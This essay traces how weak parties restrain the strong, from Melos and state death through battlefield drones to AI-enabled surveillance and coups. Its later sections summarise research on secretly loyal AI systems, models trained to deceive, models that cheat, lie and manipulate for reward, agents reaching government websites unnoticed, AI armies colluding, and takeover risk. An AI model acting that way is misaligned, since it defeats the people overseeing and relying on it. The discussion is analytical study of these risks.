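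In 416 BC Athens sent an army to Melos, a small island outside its empire, and demanded that it submit. In Hobbes's translation of Thucydides, which he made long before he wrote *Leviathan*, the Athenian envoys say that justice is at issue only between parties under equal necessity, and that otherwise the strong take what they can and "the weak yield to such conditions as they can get". The Melians answered that Athens had its own interest in fairness, since it might one day need mercy, and that attacking a neutral city would make enemies of the other neutral cities. The Athenians accepted those risks, partly because they thought sparing Melos would look weak to their subjects. When the city surrendered, they killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

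Eleven years later Athens lost its last fleet. Xenophon writes that nobody in the city slept the night the news arrived, because people expected to suffer what they had done to Melos and other places. The Melians had been right that Athens would not be safe forever. But the danger was distant and came from Sparta, so it gave the Athenians too little reason to hold back at the time.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel reached the opposite conclusion about weak states in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He argued that people are naturally equal and that nations consist of people, so nations are equal too and have the same rights. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", he wrote, and a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom. Hobbes could have agreed about the dwarf, because a dwarf can kill a sleeping giant. But a small republic usually can't destroy a powerful kingdom,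 so Vattel's claim must be about equal standing.

Sovereign equality is now a legal rule. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter (1945) bases the organisation on it, and Nauru and China each have one vote in the General Assembly. But the Charter also gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto, so the Council cannot authorise force against any of them without its consent. This concession to power is perhaps sensible, since trying to coerce a great power could start the kind of war the organisation was meant to prevent.

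### How often states disappear

In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were about a third as many states then as now. Assuming 65 states, the average state had roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of disappearing each year, half the risk of murder that Eisner estimated for European kings.

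An earlier statistical study, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004), found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945 and that there was only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Location had a clearer effect. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. This is what Hobbes called anticipation, except that the rivals seize a third state instead of attacking each other.

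There have been exceptions since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990 before an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts some occupations as violent state deaths, including those after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States did not want either country's land. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 but left its borders unchanged. So weak states have become much safer from annexation than from invasion.

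### Obedience in return for protection

The American political scientist David Lake argues in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that many weak states give a stronger state some authority over their security or economic policy in return for protection, so they are not really in a state of nature. He measured subordination to the United States partly by the number of American troops in a country and by whether it had other allies. Subordinate states spent less of their income on defence, which suggests that they trusted the protection.

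Lake holds that the dominant state has to limit itself, because the others obey only while they consider its authority legitimate. But it is hard to tell whether a weak state obeys for that reason or because it has no choice. One of his main examples is the Dominican Republic, which American troops occupied from 1916 to 1924 and entered again in 1965. Its governments may have valued American protection, but they also knew what might happen if they refused it.

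In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), David Kang describes an older hierarchy with explicit ranks. Korea, Vietnam and sometimes Japan acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior and sent him tribute, but largely governed themselves. Kang counts only two wars among the four countries from 1368 to 1841: China's invasion of Vietnam in 1407 and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592. Vietnamese rebels expelled the Chinese after twenty years, and their leader then sent tribute to the Chinese court.

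This fits poorly with Hobbes's ninth law, which assumes that people will make peace only on equal terms. Vietnam's rulers accepted a lower rank when they dealt with China, but they called themselves emperors at home. Hobbes might say their pride survived in private. Even so, the arrangement suggests that weaker parties will accept inferior status if they lose little by it and the stronger party mostly leaves them alone.

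The count of two wars makes the system look somewhat more peaceful than it was. It leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636, before the Manchus ruled China, and a Chinese expedition into Vietnam in 1788. Some peoples outside the tributary order fared far worse. In the 1750s Chinese armies destroyed the state of the Dzungars, a Mongol people in Central Asia, and most of the population died from violence, disease or hunger.

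### Why weak states survive

In *State Death*, Fazal credits much of the change after 1945 to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Some states obey it because they fear punishment, and others because they have no territorial ambitions or want stable borders. But nuclear weapons, American dominance in the West and rapid growth in trade came at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from the dates alone how much the norm contributed.

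*Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) shows that European empires took no colonial territory from each other between 1815 and 1914, while they were conquering much of Africa and Asia. They defended the double standard by calling themselves civilised and their victims barbarous. Although the restraint seems to have protected only those who could hit back, fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain it alone. The same empires had often fought over colonies in the eighteenth century, when they could also hurt each other, and they went on taking land from one another in Europe. Goettlich attributes the restraint mainly to law and shared institutions, which worked better in the colonies because Europeans had no national claims there that conflicted with them.

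Douglas Lemke's research gives another reason to be cautious about the norm. He studied both sovereign states and groups that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. According to a book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the norm after 1945 appears to have lowered death rates more for the unrecognised groups. One would expect the opposite, since the norm was meant for recognised states.

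Rivalry between great powers can protect a weak state or lead to its destruction. Austria, Prussia and Russia were rivals, and they divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. A rival helps only if it would rather risk war than let another power take the weak state, and if no one can win its consent by offering it a share of the territory.

Trade reduces the gain from conquest, because a country can buy what it would otherwise have to seize. Yet Fazal notes that African and Asian countries with commercial treaties were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted European embassies and consulates. Diplomatic recognition may have protected the countries that received it, or Europeans may have sent diplomats to places they already thought too difficult to conquer.

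Occupation can also cost more than it brings in. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of revival. But Peter Liberman found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from modern industrial societies, as Germany did from occupied France. Resistance therefore protects people best against a conqueror who is unwilling to be brutal, or who needs more cooperation than brutality can get.

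None of these explanations is enough alone. The difficulty of occupying territory is probably the main reason conquerors have often left, but people resisted occupation long before 1945, so it cannot easily explain why annexation became rare so suddenly. The norm against annexation fits the timing better, but it has depended on someone willing to enforce it, and enforcement is much easier against Iraq than against Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

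### Tests of the norm in 2025 and 2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most serious violation. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier because Russia tried to take a whole country, and warns that other powers may be tempted if Russia keeps territory and wins recognition for it. Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, notes that President Trump has suggested Ukraine should give up land to end the war, and has talked of annexing Canada and Greenland. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, see such threats as a challenge to the ban on wars of conquest.

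Schultz is less worried about the world as a whole. He estimates that 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring states have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, or 7 per cent, have active disputes that have involved military force in the past twenty years. Settled borders bring trade and clear jurisdiction, so most governments would have little to gain by reopening them. This offers some reassurance to countries such as Uruguay, but little to Taiwan, which faces an active territorial claim.

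In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face trial. In February an Israeli strike killed Khamenei. Neither operation moved a border, so neither broke the norm against annexation. Goettlich points out that international law protects a state's territory against many kinds of intervention, and that treating annexation as the only offence makes other attacks easier to excuse.

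Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, was a more direct test. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his claim to it, then withdrew the threat and said he would not use force. Denmark could not have won a war over the island, but it and its allies could threaten the United States with the loss of trade and military cooperation, which is *c* in the restraint inequality. Opposition within the United States may have mattered as much.

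### Rivals and subjects

No state has yet been fully invulnerable. Sparta threatened Athens, and the United States still faces Russian and Chinese missiles. When a great power leaves a small neighbour alone, it may be worried about how other great powers would react, so we can infer little from its restraint about what it would do without them.

Conquerors have also usually needed the people they conquered. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior British civil servants governed nearly 300 million people in India, with the help of Indian soldiers, clerks and tax collectors. The British killed protesters, but they could not have run the country if everyone had stopped working for them.

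Tasmania shows how much worse things could be for people whose labour the conquerors did not need. Britain occupied the island in 1803, partly to keep the French out, but this rivalry gave it no reason to spare the several thousand Aboriginal people who lived there. The settlers mostly wanted Aboriginal land for sheep. Disease killed many of the inhabitants, settlers killed others, and the government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. By 1847 only 47 people remained in its custody, although the descendants of women who had lived with seal hunters also survived.

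## Do cheap drones make the powerful easier to hurt?

A conqueror who does not need his victims' labour may still leave them alone if they can hurt him. Cheap drones have made it easier to hurt a stronger enemy in some wars, because a few people can use them to destroy equipment that cost thousands of times as much. If drones keep improving, and AI makes it easier to attack computers or create diseases, people might become more equally vulnerable than they are now.

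### What drones have destroyed

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Drones there often cost several hundred dollars each, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), while a modern tank costs millions. Many flights fail, but even if only one in twenty $500 drones succeeded, each hit would cost $10,000. A Ukrainian spokesman quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) says that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

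*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) estimates that drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 per cent in 2025. It cites only an interview with one Ukrainian officer, but other estimates are close. Latvian intelligence put the share at 70 to 80 per cent on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Ukraine's general staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739, about 71 per cent, to drones. Ukrainian units have a reason to overcount, because confirmed hits earn them points they can exchange for equipment, though the defence ministry says it has video of each hit.

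Drones can also reach targets far behind the front. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Even on the lower count, the drones cost far less than the bombers, most of them types that Russia no longer builds. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Washington Post columnist Max Boot, who asks what would stop China from doing the same to American bases, or North Korea to South Korean ones.

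The war at sea may be the clearest case of cheap weapons changing a stronger party's behaviour. Ukraine had hardly any navy, but Kostiuk and colleagues report that it disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet with naval drones, aerial drones and missiles. Russia moved important ships away from Crimea, and Ukraine resumed some of its grain exports by sea.

Armed groups without a recognised state have had more mixed results. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began using drones and missiles, largely from Iran, to drive many shipping companies out of the Red Sea in late 2023. In Myanmar, cheap drones helped rebels capture many army posts in 2023. The army then bought drones and jammers from abroad and retook some of the towns it had lost.

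### How much do the drones do by themselves?

Most of these drones still have a human pilot. Kostiuk and colleagues say that AI in Ukraine mainly speeds up work such as searching video for targets, while people decide whom to attack. On some drones, software steers for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or hills often cut the radio link. Some units fly three to eight drones together and use software to coordinate their routes, but nobody is yet using autonomous swarms of hundreds.

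A government that fights with drones therefore still depends on many trained people, and Andreski would expect those people to have some bargaining power. If one operator could command a thousand drones, the government would need far fewer people. A small rebel group would benefit too, if it could get a thousand drones.

### Defence and the advantages of states

In 2022 Ukraine sometimes fired missiles costing more than $1 million at Russian long-range drones that cost between $20,000 and $50,000. Russia could lose less money than Ukraine in such an exchange even if every drone failed. By 2025, Kostiuk and colleagues write, Ukraine also had interceptor drones that cost about $1,000, which reversed the cost advantage.

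Jamming is another defence. At its most effective, in 2023, it cut the accuracy of one guided artillery shell from 70 to 6 per cent. Both sides then began using drones that trail a thin optical cable. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but it makes the drones heavier and slower. Lasers may eventually be cheaper than any of these defences. Britain's defence ministry says its DragonFire laser costs about £10 a shot to fire, excluding the cost of the laser itself, but fog or rain weakens the beam.

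A cheap interceptor is of little use to someone who cannot detect an incoming attack. Ukraine's interceptors rely on radar and software, and Ukraine has also put thousands of microphones on towers and poles to pick up the sound of engines. Its attacks rely on satellite communications and on parts from China. Hodunova (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* that Ukraine awarded drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026. Ukraine is weaker than Russia, but it is a state with tens of millions of people and rich allies, and few oppressed groups could do what it has done.

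The stronger side can buy drones too. Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine* reports that Russia launched nearly five times as many attack drones in 2025 as in 2024. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, argues that an attacker will almost always be able to send more weapons than the defender can afford to stop, and that the side able to produce the most gains an advantage over time. In *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* (2024), published by Marginal Revolution, Vernon expects factories, specialised parts and AI targeting to favour large organisations if the pace of technological change slows. He notes that Hamas had some initial success against Israel in October 2023 but lacked the stocks to defend itself afterwards.

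Drones seem to help a weak party hold ground. Ifri's *Design, Destroy, Dominate* quotes Russian sources as saying that ten men or fewer can sometimes hold off a reinforced company, which normally has over a hundred. Latvian intelligence thinks drones make a decisive breakthrough less likely for either side. This helps people defend territory they already control more than it helps people restrain a government they live under.

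### What happens when both sides build more?

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in many kinds of conflict, equal increases in spending by attacker and defender help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of cyberattacks is the easiest to follow. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 useful flaws, because the defender will on average have missed 90 per cent of what the attacker found. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

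The same thing can happen on a battlefield. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate troops at a gap in the line. As both grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole line, and defenders usually have an advantage where the two sides are equally concentrated. So the pattern depends on whether the defender can cover every point of attack, and whether covering them all stops the attack.

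Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each attacking missile, and each interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the time. Two missiles get through if the attacker fires ten, and 200 get through if it fires a thousand. The defender cannot add interceptors without limit, because they would get in one another's way.

Drones might be different because they can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn. A dense enough swarm of defensive drones might therefore leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this "plausible but far from certain" when armed swarms were still speculative. Defences in Ukraine are not yet close to leaving no gaps. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted 722 drones that got past the defences in April 2026, and 595 targets hit.

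Their argument varies total spending but keeps the ratio between the two sides fixed. A ruler and a group of discontented subjects are likely to have very unequal amounts to spend, and the ruler also has much less to protect if he cares mainly about himself. He needs far fewer interceptors to cover a palace than a country. A drone crossing a border region already meets much less resistance than a missile aimed at the centre of Kyiv or Moscow, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre en Ukraine (2025-2026)*. The Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine’s New Air Power Paradigm* notes that Ukraine's deep strikes have forced the Kremlin to choose which places to leave exposed. Rulers probably won't choose their own homes, so defensive drones could make leaders safe long before anyone else.

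### Computer attacks and disease

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers may gain first if AI helps both sides find flaws in software. But AI tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender, so Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect ambiguous. In the long run, defenders should win if they can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

AI systems are becoming much better at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the newest systems did better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend predicted. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

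These results show what AI systems can do, but the weak benefit only if they can use those systems. A company can refuse dangerous requests from the public and give governments or large firms a version with fewer restrictions. Anyone can use an openly released model, but a rich target can use the same model to find and repair its own flaws.

There is less evidence that AI has made biology an equalizer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6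 per cent).

The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The result is fairly reassuring about what novices could do with AI in 2025, but newer models may help them more, and the trial did not test experts.

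A disease would also be a poor weapon for enforcing fair treatment. It could spread to the people who released it, and they could not aim it at the ruler who had wronged them. Either problem could make a threat to release it hard to believe.

### Hurting the strong does not make the weak safe

Ukraine has destroyed bombers and warships but has not been able to protect its people. In the first half of 2026, monitors verified 1,396 civilians killed and 7,978 injured, 37 per cent more than in the same period of 2025 (UN News, 2026). Long-range missiles and drones caused most of the increase. Similarly, the Houthis frightened ships away but could not stop American and Israeli aircraft from bombing Yemen.

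A threat from the weak gives the strong a reason for restraint only if they expect restraint to make them safer. They may not expect this if they cannot tell who attacked them.

In the restraint inequality, *L* is the loss to the party that decides, so it also matters who suffers. A ruler who can replace his soldiers and suppress protest may count their deaths as a small part of *L*. Russia kept fighting in 2026 even though, by Ukraine's count, it was losing tens of thousands of soldiers a month. Drones have made soldiers, ships and tanks much easier to destroy, but there is less evidence that they have made rulers personally afraid.

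### Easy destruction and stronger policing

Weapons that let almost anyone kill millions would endanger rulers along with everyone else. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that scientists discover how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to keep the method secret, but someone would eventually leak or rediscover it. He thinks people would then destroy many cities, and that even in the optimistic case governments would respond with constant monitoring, police raids and harsh punishments.

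Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake.
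- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him as saying that his case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. For some dangers he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

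Like Hobbes, Bostrom treats the danger people pose to one another as a reason for a stronger common power. But most people in Hobbes's account fear death, so a sovereign can restrain them by threatening to punish them afterwards. That threat doesn't work on someone willing to die, so the police have to stop him beforehand. Since they don't know who he is, they may have to watch everyone.

Such a person also gives a ruler no reason to govern better, because he would attack a just government as readily as an unjust one. He does give the ruler a good reason to watch the population, and frightened subjects may well agree to be watched. The same surveillance could then expose people plotting against the ruler because he had wronged them. Their chance of success would fall steeply, as it did for the 20 conspirators in the earlier example. A technology that made everyone dangerous could therefore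 leave the ruler harder to hurt than before.

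## Could AI make some people invulnerable to the rest?

Hobbes wrote that the weak can kill the strong by plotting in secret or by joining with others who are in the same danger. No ruler has been able to prevent both, because every ruler has needed people to look for plots and to guard him, and any of those people could join a plot. AI might do both jobs, along with much of the work that now gives a ruler a reason to keep his subjects alive and cooperative.

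Most arguments that AI could make some people invulnerable concern systems that nobody has built yet. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone on tasks for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further, and he wrote that he did not mean to present the risks as certain or even likely. He adds that the pace of the physical world may slow such a system down. This matters because a would-be tyrant who had the system but no robots would still need people to carry out the plan.

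### Finding plots early

The political philosopher Chris Bertram, in *Into the darkness?* (2026), fears that AI will make resistance to tyranny impossible. People who want to resist have to find one another, argue and plan. If AI analyses their conversations as they happen, the police can arrest them before they act. Bertram doubts that anyone could even hide a regime's victims, as some people did in Nazi Germany. An extra person in the basement would change the readings from the heating and other connected devices, making the house stand out from its neighbours.

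Partly automated surveillance already exists. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reported that a police system in Xinjiang flagged people for reasons such as using too much electricity, but relied on human officers to investigate them. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informers to watch 16 million people, and the regime still fell in 1989.

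Investigators matter because surveillance software can flag innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 50 million are plotting against the ruler. His software flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. That gives him a list of 990 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people. He can pay officers to sort through the list, or he can arrest everyone on it and make enemies of about 50,000 families. If AI could also do the sorting, surveillance would become much more useful to him.

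Surveillance also affects groups much more than individuals. The table extends the earlier example, in which each member of a conspiracy might give the plot away, and shows the chance that the plot stays secret.

| Chance that each member gives it away | One plotter | Five plotters | Twenty plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |

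AI would probably end secret confederacies long before it caught every lone attacker, because a lone attacker has nobody to send messages to. The ruler would therefore still have some reason to be afraid, but not necessarily a reason to govern well.

A commenter on Bertram's essay is more hopeful and expects AI surveillance to be easy to break. He recalls that resistance groups in Paraguay under the dictator Alfredo Stroessner circulated a comic in an invented alien language. A new code might hide what people are saying for a while, but using one could attract attention, and AI is likely to be better at breaking codes than Stroessner's police were.

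People can also resist without secrecy. In September 2025, young Nepalis brought down their prime minister within two days, after organising largely on social media, where anyone could read much of what they planned. Police killed protesters on the first day, but the government could not regain control. A ruler facing an open revolt needs enough people or machines that will use force for him.

### Soldiers and police who cannot refuse

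*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways security forces tie a government to its people. A government cannot badly mistreat its forces, or the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders.

In October 2025, soldiers from an army unit in Madagascar urged the security forces not to fire on protesters and then joined the crowd. President Andry Rajoelina fled. The protesters could not have removed him so quickly without the soldiers, but it was the unit's colonel who then took power.

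Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. They call an AI workforce "singularly loyal" if it obeys one person or a small group. In one of their scenarios, a country replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations.

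Someone plotting a coup may not need many robots. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI systems. This would remove the greatest danger to a dictator, which is his own allies, and he would no longer have to share the proceeds of power with his generals.

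The second danger they describe is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell his AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him while appearing to serve everyone. That generation could do the same to its successor, until systems with a hidden allegiance were running a country's weapons. Davidson and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers trained AI systems to deceive users, but say the deception was basic and easy to discover. They expect such deception to become harder to detect, particularly if inspectors have weaker AI than the company they inspect.

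As of late 2026, no government is known to have replaced its soldiers or police in this way. Most military drones still have human pilots, and Davidson and colleagues stress that the dangers they describe depend on AI far more capable than 2025's. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1, but robots must still improve significantly before they can match people at every task.

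AI companies, like guards, can also refuse to cooperate. In *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column translated into Bulgarian, Mukunda describes a fierce dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over the company's refusal to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. Such a refusal protects people only while the government cannot get a good enough model elsewhere.

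### Doing without people's work

Even a ruler who is safe from attack loses something if his subjects stop working. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of what governments do for people. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century.

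If AI did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. Strikes would also lose their force because, as Davidson and colleagues note, AI systems could replace the strikers. The value of people's cooperation, *c* in the restraint inequality, would fall towards zero.

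A government could share the new wealth by paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for money, instead of the state depending on their taxes. The state would lose one reason to listen to its citizens, and they would have a reason not to annoy it.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies and countries that keep people in jobs that AI does better may lose to those that do not, so even leaders who would prefer to keep human workers come under pressure to replace them. Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar describes a future in which voters go along with a few oligarchs because everyone is getting richer, while the oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and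 what people hear.

Oil wealth is a useful but imperfect comparison. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found any. So a democracy can survive even if the government doesn't depend on taxpayers. But Norway still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, and a fully automated state would not need them.

Full automation is also a demanding assumption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while even a tenth of essential jobs still needed people, those workers could have considerable bargaining power. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* names software-writing agents as the product that has made AI companies large amounts of money. Rulers still need people to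 run their ports, farms and hospitals.

### A lead over other organised groups

A foreign government has its own soldiers and workers, so a ruler cannot make himself safe from it by automating his own police. He would need much better weapons, or the ability to disable that government's computers. The third danger Davidson and colleagues describe is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning and hacking. They estimate that, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a leading company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of it by 2030. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

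In late 2026 the leading AI companies are close in capability. Cotra (2026) wrote in June, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest Astra model equalled Anthropic's newest Fable model on one capability index and was three points behind on another.

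Even a short lead in AI can be useful in hacking. Noahpinion reports that Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and argues that defenders will probably need models as good as the attackers'. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and hacking. He thought some future discoveries could have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead. But a country without such models might equally worry about the Americans.

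So far rivals have caught up quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, eleven days later, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore run it. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Open weights of that size help governments and large firms much more than they help a dissident with a laptop.

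A lead of a few months might mean much more if AI took over AI research. Suppose a company three months ahead of its rivals speeds up its research tenfold. By the time its rivals do the same three months later, it has made as much progress as it would have in 30 months at the old pace. It is less certain that the company could turn this progress into a military advantage in time, since building factories and testing weapons take time.

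### Attacking the machines

An AI-based army depends on data centres, electricity and chips. Data centres are too large to hide and cannot be moved, and one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, if necessary, by attacking data centres. The threat is fairly credible because the rivals would have so much to lose by waiting, but it might fail if they did not realise how far the project had got.

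Thieves could also copy a model's weights, so the owner would no longer be the only one who has them. He can guard against losing the weights by storing copies in several countries, but the copies are useless without data centres to run them, and building spare data centres is much more expensive than copying a file.

Some of this hardware may move into orbit. IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026) reports that in November 2026 American regulators authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for an orbital computing system, though the company had not yet deployed them. A crowd can surround a data centre or cut its power but cannot reach a satellite, although several states have shown that they can destroy one.

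### AI systems that disobey

A ruler who replaces his guards with AI has to trust the AI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, there would be a roughly 50% chance of AI systems taking over.

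There have been smaller failures already. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year without the company noticing. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, there is little evidence that agents in such incidents acted of their own volition. That is a fair warning against reading human motives into software, but a ruler whose robots opened the gates would be just as exposed whether the cause was a hidden goal or a programming error.

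Davidson and colleagues consider a plotter who attempts a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed, and the systems might then take power from him. Cotra adds that AI systems running rival armies could cooperate against both governments, perhaps because their makers trained them in similar ways. A ruler who understood these risks might keep some human guards, and so remain somewhat vulnerable to other people. His subjects would gain little if he kept none, because AI systems that turned on him would not necessarily treat them any better.

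### Rulers still have bodies

Guards cannot stop a ruler from getting ill and growing old. Bertram counts ageing and death among the few things that will still remove some leaders. But regimes have usually survived a dictator's natural death, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could go on pursuing a coup leader's goals long after the coup. People could therefore remain subject to his orders after he dies.

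AI can also help others reach a ruler. Mukunda mentions reports that American forces used Anthropic's systems in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, who was well guarded against his own people. Cotra imagines intelligent drones that can quickly hunt down anyone anywhere, and thinks people might then need AI surveillance and drone police to prevent assassinations. If she is right, AI could protect a president while making anyone without such defences much easier to kill.

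### Who would be safe from whom?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) estimates a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If those two conditions together have a 50 per cent chance of being met, the risk from this source is about 11.5 per cent. The essay was posted under the name nonplus in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Its estimate has wide ranges and combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, so it is better evidence of one informed person's worries than of the true probability.

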